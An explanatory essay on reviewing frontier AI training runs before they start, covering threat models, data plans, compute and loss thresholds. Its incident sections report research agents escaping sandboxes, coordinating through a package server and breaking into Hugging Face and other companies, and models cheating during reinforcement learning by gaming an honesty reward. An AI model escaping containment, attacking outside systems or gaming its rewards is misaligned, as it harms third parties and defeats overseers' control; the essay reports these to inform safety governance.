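# Reviewing research intent, threats and data before a large AI training run

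## What a review before training is

A pre-run review is a documented examination of a planned AI training run, finished before the run starts, in which the reviewers can approve, change, delay or cancel the plan. It mainly concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A large AI model starts as a long list of numbers, called weights, that encode nothing. The developer trains it by running a program that adjusts the weights step by step until the model predicts an enormous body of text and other data well. The run often takes months and uses many thousands of chips, and there is no model to test until it is under way.

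The proposal is a few years old. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) called for a "training risk assessment" separate from the one before deployment. The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) on 27 October of that year, five days before the country hosted the AI Safety Summit. The government's paper covers nine groups of practices, from securing model weights to labelling AI-generated content, and presents them as options rather than requirements. It recommended that developers assess risk before development as well as before deployment. It also suggested that they send the authorities a description of each run in advance, with an argument for why the risk was acceptable, but it did not specify which authority would read that argument. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leading companies turned some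 of these recommendations into voluntary commitments.

### From small experiments to release

Frontier companies publish little about how they build their models, so a good account of the sequence of steps comes from a university institute. In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team (2026) documented six open models that it trained at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the largest with about 375 billion weights. Pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict a large body of data, usually takes most of the compute, so the team settled its main choices beforehand with small experiments. It fitted a rule across model sizes for the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and chose its data mixture based on the test scores the team predicted for the full-size run.

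The developer then decides whether to commit the compute, and little about this decision is usually made public. One exception came on 30 November 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, announced that pretraining of its next model would start in January instead of November. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he wanted better security and better alignment, which is the fit between a model's behaviour and what people intend. The company will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. No incident prompted the delay; Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had raised the standards a model must meet before training. Smaller research continued in the meantime, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026),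 so a developer can delay a large run without stopping all its research.

Pretraining is itself divided into stages. The K2 Team trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in two phases, changing the data mixture for the second. In a shorter continuation, which it calls mid-training, the team trained the model on about 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen tokens, including records of AI agents carrying out tasks. It also increased the length of text the model can take in at once from about 8,000 tokens to 512,000.

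Post-training, the later training that shapes behaviour and skills, took 13.3 days. Part of it was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program scores the results, and training strengthens whatever succeeded. The team made five versions of the model this way, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while abstaining when appropriate. Merging them took a few minutes. A final round of training on worked demonstrations then dealt with the gaps found in testing.

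The remaining stages are internal deployment, meaning the model's use inside the company that built it, and release. Release ranges from a small trial to publishing the weights, which nobody can undo. Reviewers can step in at any transition between stages, though they have different material to review each time.

| Point of review | What reviewers have to go on | What they can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
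| Before pretraining | Older models, small experiments, written plans | The new model itself |
| At checkpoints during training | Tests of a half-trained model | Further gains in ability |
| Before a large post-training stage | The pretrained model and the plan for the stage | The skills the stage would add |
| Before internal deployment | Tests of the trained model | Use by staff, including use in further AI research |
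| Before release | The fullest tests, and experience from internal use | Public access |

The major companies routinely test models before release, so the debate is now about reviewing them earlier. Amodei (2026) puts risk assessment first among five principles for US legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that companies would have to complete an assessment every time they began training a new frontier model or deployed it internally. According to Mathur, it would cover alignment, monitoring and security risks. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) notes that Anthropic has already begun to assess its own training and internal use.

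### The five parts

The developer writes five things down before the run. Each deals with a different question:

- Intended-use statement: why is the developer training this model, who will use it and for what, and which uses does the developer rule out?
- Threat model: how could the model lead to serious harm, through which actor and which steps, with what capability, and past which safeguards?
- Data plan: what will the model learn from, where does the material come from, what does the developer remove, and how does it keep others from tampering with the rest?
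- Capability forecast: what will the finished model be able to do?
- Stopping conditions: what finding, before or during the run, would make the developer delay, pause or abandon it?

Suppose a company plans a model for software engineers. Its intended-use statement covers writing and repairing code for customers' own systems and rules out attacks on anyone else's. Its threat model describes a criminal group of modest skill using the model to break into a hospital network, which would require the model to carry out several steps of an intrusion without help. The company then forecasts how many of those steps the finished model will manage, based on its predecessor and on small trial models. If the forecast is most of them, the company can remove working attack code from the data plan or add a stopping condition, such as pausing training if a half-trained version completes the whole intrusion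 before the company has secured the weights. A change to one part of the review usually requires rechecking the others.

Most of this also appears in the UK government's list of what a developer could share before training. The list covers the intended uses and users, the training data, evidence from small models that the full run is not too dangerous, the dangerous capabilities the developer predicts, and the developer's plans for testing during and after the run. It also includes two items outside the five parts, which are the most compute the developer plans to use, with its location and supplier, and any outside experts and affected groups that took part in the design or the risk assessment.

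The government covered stopping conditions under a separate heading. It asked for thresholds specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed them. It also suggested a lower threshold as a buffer, to trigger action before a model came near the dangerous one. But it doubted that anyone could yet write a set of tests that would catch every risk, and it wanted expert forecasts and unexpected findings to count as well.

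Older industries can set more exact limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the US aviation standard that failures which would prevent continued safe flight should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards, as a stand-in for risk. But the harm an ability does also depends on who is trying to exploit it and what stands in their way, which is a good reason to write the threat model separately from the forecast. According to IISD's summary, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review that the UK government commissioned, also lists threat modelling and capability evaluation as separate practices.

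### Documents and checks that resemble it

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking capability thresholds to safeguards. It applies to every model the company builds until the company amends it, whereas a pre-run review concerns one run. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company's framework 75% for its go/no-go procedure, praising its detailed criteria but finding it too vague about who decides and when. Someone has to settle both points for each run. The company promises to stop development if a model reaches a critical threshold and no mitigation works, but the decision it describes most fully is a leadership team's approval of a model for release.

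Anthropic's policy comes closer in content to a review before training. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that version 3.0 provides for Risk Reports every three to six months, which set out threat models, evidence and safeguards. However, the reports follow the calendar, so a training run could start between two of them.

System cards, by contrast, describe the intended uses, limits and test results of models that already exist. A pre-run review has some of the same headings but covers a model that has not yet been trained, so a developer should be wary of simply copying them across. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies had adopted such documents unevenly and that most did not systematically examine how people might misuse a system.

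A pre-release evaluation tests the trained model, so it cannot be done before the run. The nearest substitute is to test predecessors and similar models, which the UK government recommended as a way to see how dangerous abilities grow with size. Any prediction about the new model is then an extrapolation, which may turn out to be wrong after training.

In an audit, an independent outsider examines the developer's model or its claims and reaches a separate judgement. A pre-run review could itself be audited. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports independent audits of the risk assessments Amodei wants but asks who would carry them out and who would decide whether an assessment was good enough. Mowshowitz argues that a company could probably game such an assessment, and cites Anthropic, which wrote one framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept its own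 policy alongside it. That worry seems stronger before a run, when the auditor has no finished model to check the paperwork against.

Engineering launch checks are the easiest to confuse with a pre-run review because they happen at the same time. *Small Experiments, Cheaper Decisions* (2026) describes a miniature example. The experimenters began with a two-minute test that their instruments worked, screened twelve candidate settings for five minutes each, and then gave fewer candidates more time, up to twelve hours for the last three. Before each longer stage, they wrote down the condition for moving on to it. Safety reviewers could benefit from doing the same, but these tests were meant to find good settings with little computing time. A run can pass every such check and still produce a model that its developer cannot secure.

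Extensive planning for a training run is weak evidence that anyone has assessed its risks. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that risk assessment is part of planning any frontier run, so sharing it with a government would add little work. The K2 Team's account gives some reason to doubt that planning includes such an assessment. The advance decisions it describes concern learning rates and data, and its outline of the lifecycle puts the safety check last. This account covers only one institute, which builds open models, and the largest companies may well do more.

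### Large changes after pretraining

A single review at the start is becoming less adequate, because pretraining accounts for less of a model's ability than it used to. The International AI Safety Report found that improvements increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that in small models, the best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning rises with the budget, from about 20% at 50 million weights to about 28% at 680 million. Frontier models are far larger, so these percentages may not apply to them, but the upward trend is consistent with the Safety Report's finding.

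A large reinforcement-learning stage can also make the original review out of date, even if it uses little compute. The developer chooses new tasks and environments, which the pretraining data plan may not have covered. Practice with tools and long tasks may give the model an ability that the threat model assumed it lacked. If the developer based its forecast on pretraining alone, the forecast was for a different model, and the stopping conditions may rely on tests that are now too easy. It is then sensible to write the five parts again and give the reviewers the same power to refuse.

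In 2023, the UK government's paper suggested new risk assessments after fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) or other substantial changes that could make a model more dangerous, such as giving it access to tools. A change of method can matter too. Mathur reports that Anthropic now assesses significant algorithmic advances before using them in training, both for safety and for how well people can monitor the resulting model. The case for a full review rests on an expected jump in what the model can do, so adjusting a chatbot's tone doesn't need one.

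Rules that are triggered only by a new model can miss such a jump. Under the European Commission's guidelines on its AI Act, which PPC Land quotes, a model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run". Anything the same developer later does to the model belongs to that lifecycle and never counts as a new model, as the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains. The developer's duties continue through every later phase, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. But the lifecycle definition does not make the start of a large reinforcement-learning stage a new point for deciding whether to proceed.

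## Why review before training and not only before release

Reviewers who wait until release have a finished model to test, which is a large advantage. The case for adding an earlier review rests on four premises:

1. A model can cause serious harm before its release.
2. Some choices are cheap to make before training and costly to correct afterwards.
3. Reviewers can know enough before the run to judge it.
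4. A review can change the decision.

Harm that could occur before release would be a reason to review the plan before training, and so would problems that are expensive to correct later. But an early review helps only if the reviewers can judge the plan and have some power to change it.

Experts favour early review almost as strongly as review before release. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023) reports a survey by Jonas Schuett and colleagues, who sent 50 proposed practices to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society and received 51 replies. Of the respondents, 94% somewhat or strongly agreed that companies should assess risks before training a powerful model, and 98% that they should do so before deployment, a difference of about two people. But the researchers chose whom to invite, and respondents could agree without saying how much delay they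 would accept. The survey measures support for early review but does not test the four premises.

### Harm before release

The most serious known case began during training. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company started reinforcement-learning runs in May and June 2026 for several research models that it did not intend to release. It trained one of them for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other abilities, according to its technical report. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that mostly had no internet access, and some of their tasks required files they could not reach. On 12 May, an agent left a note on an internal server that supplied software packages, asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board. By 26 May, agents were also using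 the server to get onto the internet.

In July OpenAI tested the model on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, with reduced safeguards to measure its full ability. Agents that got stuck looked for the answers elsewhere. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and ran commands on 41 of its production servers. About 1,200 agents were involved that week, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI did not connect its models with the break-in until 20 July.

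A review tied to release would not have covered this model, because OpenAI did not plan to release it. Tighter isolation would probably have stopped the break-in, and no reviewer could have listed in advance the unknown software flaws that the agents exploited. But OpenAI was training a model to keep going and to work with others, so reviewers could have asked what it would do with a task it couldn't solve and who would be watching, and the answers would have worried them. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and these accounted for 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. The company's monitors did not run on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

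OpenAI's later analysis also found that cheating and serious unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the model. Containment could have kept that model away from Hugging Face. A review of the training plan might have produced a better-behaved model if it had led OpenAI to repair the impossible tasks.

The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google were simpler. In each case, a model under test had internet access it should not have had. All three companies used Irregular, an Israeli company that builds and runs security tests.

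Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents that the company found when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. In one, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. A later search found a fourth incident, from January 2026. At Meta, a model exploited a security flaw in another company's service. Irregular blamed the same test environment fault that Anthropic had already disclosed, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google's incidents dated from May but became public only later. Its Gemini model broke into the systems of three companies, one of which had the same name as the fictional target, and stopped each time once it identified the systems as real. Engadget's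 *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google had seen no need to disclose the incidents publicly because the companies suffered no harm.

Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and the same seems true of Meta's and Google's incidents. A pre-run review would have helped only if it had covered the test partner's network settings, which a document about training would be unlikely to include.

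Training may still have affected how the models behaved once they were online. Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a separate experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed reinforcement-learning environments (settings in which a model attempts tasks) where they had found that models could cheat or already had. The resulting model attacked simulated company systems to succeed at its tasks, while the same model before this training did nothing as severe. This is good evidence that reviewers should examine training tasks, but it does not prove that doing so would have prevented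 the real incidents. Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, which did not become more frequent during training.

Testers cannot always seal the test environment. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately gave agents access to the open internet to see what they could do. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, and AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Testing a dangerous model is itself dangerous, so someone has to assess the danger before the tests begin.

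None of these incidents was a catastrophe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and that the economic damage was minimal. He fears a group of agents that are just as misaligned but more capable. In September he thought such a group could exist within 6 to 12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. Models have already done harm before release, but serious harm is still a forecast, though the Hugging Face break-in makes it much easier to believe.

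### What costs more to fix later

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), whose lead authors work at the non-profit SaferAI, argues that much of the work on risk can proceed alongside development. It proposes that a developer first set a risk tolerance, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The developer then decides which test results would indicate that level of risk, and how well its safeguards must perform if a model produces those results. If the safeguards fall short, development stops until they improve.

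One team can do this preparation, and make a first prediction of which safeguards the model will require, while another team prepares the run, because neither task needs the finished model. After training begins, the remaining work is to measure the model against the thresholds and to run open-ended searches for dangers that nobody had thought of. The total work may not shrink, but less of it falls when the model is ready and everyone is waiting.

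Campos and colleagues also observe that developers have few safeguards against the gravest risks, so a model's capability is the main thing they can adjust. This is arguably a better reason for early review than the time saved. Training adds capability, and a developer can limit it most cheaply before paying for the run.

The argument for reviewing before training rests on reasoning rather than measurement, and the figures from 2026 are incomplete. In February, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to cheat during reinforcement learning. The model addressed notes to a reviewer nobody had mentioned and piled up caveats to exploit a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to an earlier checkpoint, losing three days of training, and changed the environments. OpenAI understood its problem much later. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model behind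 the Hugging Face incident and the models derived from it. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

The contrast between three days and the loss of a model is limited evidence for acting early, because the two faults were different and Anthropic caught its fault by watching the run, not by reviewing the plan. Its experience in April is closer to a pre-run review. The company had been producing environments faster than it could check them, so it froze changes to them for about a month. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including broken tasks and opportunities to cheat, and Anthropic required each repaired environment to pass a new check before it could enter another run. A month is a long time, but much of it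 went on clearing a backlog, and a developer that checked environments as it made them might need far less.

Some problems are easy to correct late. When OpenAI reran the ExploitGym tests on its models with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, their tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some cases. A pre-run review therefore doesn't need to settle every filter in the eventual product and can concentrate on what later safeguards address poorly, such as the tasks a model will practise, the monitoring of the run and the security of the weights. The weights need protection from the moment they are worth stealing. By April, Anthropic had decided that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It eventually moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and finding them would have been easier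 before the model existed.

### Judging a model that does not exist yet

A sceptic can reply that only testing reveals a model's risks. Anthropic's stated reason for testing before release is that developers do not yet know what the model can do. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) explains why the risks are so hard to assess. To judge whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon, a company would want to know which weapons and which people to consider, how much a model could help those people, and how to recognise a model that could provide that help. There are no past cases to study and no statistics on frequency. US nuclear regulators have an easier job because their risk assessments cover only accidents that could damage a reactor's core, which are limited in number. Karnofsky thinks that firm answers about AI may not be possible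 until clearly dangerous systems exist.

This is the strongest objection, and it rules out any review that claims to know exactly what the finished model will do. It is weaker against a review with a narrower aim. Forecasts of particular abilities can go wrong, but reviewers mainly need to decide whether the model could plausibly become too capable for the safeguards that will be ready for it. Older models and small trial runs provide some evidence about that. In August, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it trained and tested at a smaller scale to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. The company was both testing and reviewing before the run, so developers don't have to choose between them.

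Tests of a finished model can also miss serious misalignment. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not detect misalignment as severe as its incidents revealed. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. Reviewers reading only a plan might well have missed this too. Still, the failure is a reason not to skip the early review on the assumption that testing will catch everything.

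Karnofsky proposes starting with imperfect practices and improving them quickly. AI companies release products without waiting for a complete analysis, and he thinks they should approach risk management the same way. A company would adopt a rough commitment, try it, and revise it when it finds problems. He would like critics to focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often a company revises its commitments and whether it lists its open questions and eventually resolves them. The alternative is to halt AI development or leave it unregulated until methods mature, which could take decades.

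That seems right as a case for beginning now, but iteration suits software products because a company can release many versions and fix the bad ones. It makes few very large training runs and may not be able to undo the harm from one. OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their rules in the summer of 2026, but only after their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Reviewers could learn with less harm by writing down what they expect of a model before training and comparing that with the test results afterwards.

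### Whether a review changes anything

Developers do sometimes change their plans. Fortune (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused some of its development for safety reasons for the first time. The company had found that Astra, then an unreleased model, might have cyberattack abilities at the "Critical" level of its safety framework, and the framework committed it to pausing at that level. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, but its own account gives both the incident and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down. It is therefore hard to say how much the written commitment contributed.

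Developers can also withdraw written commitments. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It still paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments on pre-release models for several weeks after the July incidents, and it later delayed its next pretraining run until January. Anthropic made both choices itself, so they are evidence that developers can be persuaded to wait, but much weaker evidence that a reviewer could make them wait.

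The worry about empty paperwork is serious, because in 2026 people at both OpenAI and Anthropic saw real warnings and carried on. An OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. According to OpenAI, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test on 27 June, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. At Anthropic, human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings about training environments as false alarms. These people were all dealing with misbehaviour by actual models. A reviewer reading about a hypothetical model has less cause for alarm and will probably sign off even more easily.

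OpenAI changed its live monitoring so that staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. A pre-run review could also make waiting the default, so that a run starts only once the developer has produced evidence that it is safe. Independent evaluators would also help. Amodei proposes, and Anthropic has committed to, having them work inside the company with employee-like access and assess training pipelines as well as finished models. They would be much harder to mislead with a tidy document because they could inspect the training environments themselves.

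The remaining objection is competition. According to Firstpost, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the withdrawn promise by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Precautions do take money and time. OpenAI says that its stricter security brought great expense and delay to its research, and that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference (running models) that it monitors.

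Working in parallel, as Campos and colleagues propose, makes a review quick if it ends in approval, but it doesn't help a company whose reviewers say no while its rivals keep training. That company needs its rivals to be under the same rule. Amodei wants AI companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and he accepts that some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles.

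He also asks what a company would do with the extra time. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones, but that today's models give researchers plenty to study. OpenAI spent its two weeks strengthening its research systems, attacking them to find weaknesses and extending its monitoring. Reviewers who ask for a delay should be just as specific about what work it is for and what result would end it.

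## Which runs and changes should trigger a review

An AI company runs many small training jobs for every frontier model it builds, and it could not prepare five documents for each. It needs a rule that picks out the jobs worth reviewing from their plans, before training starts. Most rules so far use training compute, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). A developer has to budget for compute in advance, and an outsider can roughly check the figure against the number of chips.

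### Estimating compute from a plan

The usual estimate for pretraining is a short multiplication:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights. To predict a token, the model multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes 2 operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about 4 more per weight.

Suppose a developer plans a model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion tokens of pretraining data. The estimated training compute is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations a second and averages 40% of that in practice, the run needs about 2.8 million chip-days, or about three months on 30,000 chips. If the company has reserved 60,000 chips for those three months, reviewers should ask what the other 30,000 are for.

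The word "active" matters because many large models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes a model from Marin, an open research project, with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active. Its training compute of 10^23 FLOP implies about a trillion training tokens. Putting all 129 billion parameters into the formula would give a compute estimate about eight times too high.

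The formula can also underestimate compute. It leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. This omission hardly matters at 8,000 tokens but can be large at the 512,000 that the K2 Team reached. The formula also excludes small trial runs and the compute another model uses to write synthetic training data.

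Reinforcement learning requires a different calculation because the model first generates its own attempts, using about 2 operations per active parameter for each token, and then learns from them, using about 6. If the example developer generates 9.4 trillion tokens of attempts and trains on each once, this stage uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP and brings the total to 1.26 × 10^26. The estimate for this stage is less certain because a developer may discard most of the attempts or train on the good ones several times.

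### Which lines the example run crosses

The run passes 10^25 FLOP about a tenth of the way through pretraining. It finishes pretraining 4% short of 10^26 FLOP and passes that threshold after 13% of the reinforcement-learning stage's compute.

Whether the model crosses 10^26 depends on the counting rule. California's SB 53 adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run, which puts the model over the line. The same model would be under it if a law counted only pretraining, or treated each stage as a separate run. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it as a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute. Here a third would be 3.2 × 10^25, so a second company could carry out the same reinforcement-learning stage, produce the same finished model, and stay just under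 that threshold.

Before the first stage begins, the developer should add up the compute for every stage it plans and use that total to decide whether the run needs a review. If the review waited until the run passed 10^26, the company would already have spent three months and most of its budget. Compute estimates can easily be wrong by 10% or 20%, so a plan that falls just below a threshold should count as above it.

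| Trigger | Where it comes from | The example run |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act; Anthropic's recommendation since June 2026 | Over, early in pretraining |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Over only if reinforcement learning counts |
| 10^23 FLOP, mainly on biological sequences | US executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in 2025 | Outside, because its data are general |
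| Two, four or six times more effective compute | Early safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Depends on the previous model |
| Expected capability | Developers' safety frameworks | Depends on the forecast |
| A limit on pretraining loss | OpenAI's chief scientist, November 2026 | Depends on pretraining alone |

The compute threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than the general one because a small specialised model might be dangerous in its own field. That reasoning still seems right, but the order left a gap by applying the lower threshold only to models trained "primarily" on biological data. The example developer could add 42 billion tokens of genetic sequences to its run using about 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the pretraining compute. The model might learn a lot of biology, but it would not be primarily biological, so the lower threshold would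 not apply.

### How well compute tracks capability

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set new performance records. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Jared Kaplan disclosed this on 4 December and attributed it to rapid progress in algorithms. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run. The example run, at 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP, could therefore produce a weaker model than several that fall below the 10^26 threshold.

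IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's view that relying on the 10^26 FLOPs threshold alone left a serious event, the Hugging Face incident, outside the rules. Anthropic supported 10^26 as a starting point when it backed SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. That recommendation deserves some credence because McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, given the company's belief that it trains more efficiently than they do.

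Even a threshold of 10^25 FLOP may soon be too high. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes how the small AI developer matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open Chinese model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. Magic used roughly 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, around half of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. It then trained a model with ten times as much compute, still only about a sixth of the threshold, for about $4 million. That model beat every openly available base model (one that has had pretraining only) at predicting text.

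*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts many models and tests on one scale, so that models can be compared even if they never took the same test. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls tenfold in about 15 months. Lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would therefore offset about 15 months of progress. After that, a model trained just under the new threshold could be as capable as one trained just under the old threshold was when the change was made.

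The sixfold figure is an average and may be somewhat high for this purpose, because developers may have tuned later models to the tests. But even at threefold a year, the lower line would last only about two years, so any fixed number needs a date on which someone must revise it.

Compute is still a useful trigger because a developer that uses ten times as much with unchanged methods should expect a considerably better model. It is also the only trigger in the table that reviewers can calculate without forecasting how the run will turn out. It works best as a low threshold for starting a review, but falling below it is poor evidence that a run is harmless.

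### Effective compute and expected capability

Developers use effective compute to try to account for improvements in training methods. The developer multiplies the compute it will use by the efficiency it has gained since a reference model. If it now needs a third as much compute for the same result, 10^25 FLOP count as 3 × 10^25. In their early safety frameworks, OpenAI planned to test its models after every twofold increase in effective compute, Anthropic after every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after every sixfold increase.

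The gain is hard to measure because some methods help large runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented illustration in which switching to a mixture of experts improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25. Suppose the example developer makes this switch, and its previous model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to pretrain without it. Pretraining would represent a 2.1-fold increase in effective compute if the developer measured the gain in tiny experiments, but a 7.7-fold increase if it measured near full scale. A fourfold trigger would therefore require a review only if the developer used the near-full-scale measurement.

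A developer can skip this conversion and ask directly what the model will be able to do. The developer's safety framework may already list the abilities that matter. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of helping people with only basic technical training to make and use biological or chemical weapons. A run would then need review if the developer expects it to bring the model close to one of those abilities.

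Expected capability is the trigger closest to what reviewers care about, but it is also the easiest to avoid, because the company that wants to train the model writes the forecast. An optimistic research team can persuade itself that the new model will fall just short of the threshold. Expected capability should therefore bring additional runs into review, and a low forecast should never be enough to exempt a large run from review entirely.

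### The proposal to use loss

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using a pretrained model's loss, also known as log-perplexity, as a measure that lies between compute and capability. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token in text it was not trained on, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.69 is the uncertainty of choosing between two equally likely tokens.

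In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on text from the company's own codebase. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities somewhere between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, and not to go beyond it until they can understand and monitor models well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to today's monitoring of chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He does not give a number for the limit.

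Loss has an advantage over compute as a trigger because a better method lowers loss even when compute stays the same. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins and try to forecast it before pretraining. The Marin team published a predicted loss of 2.252 before its run, and the final loss was slightly lower.

A loss limit near 0.70 would also matter soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's best unreleased model in November had a loss of 0.732. At the recent pace, the company would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in about 11 weeks, rather than the nearly a year and a half it would have taken at the old pace.

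The main weakness, which Pachocki acknowledges, is that loss doesn't capture what a model gains after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but lists this as one of three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The figures below are losses on OpenAI's test text and scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

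| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was clearly stronger. In the example run, the reinforcement-learning stage uses nearly a quarter of the compute but would not change the pretraining loss.

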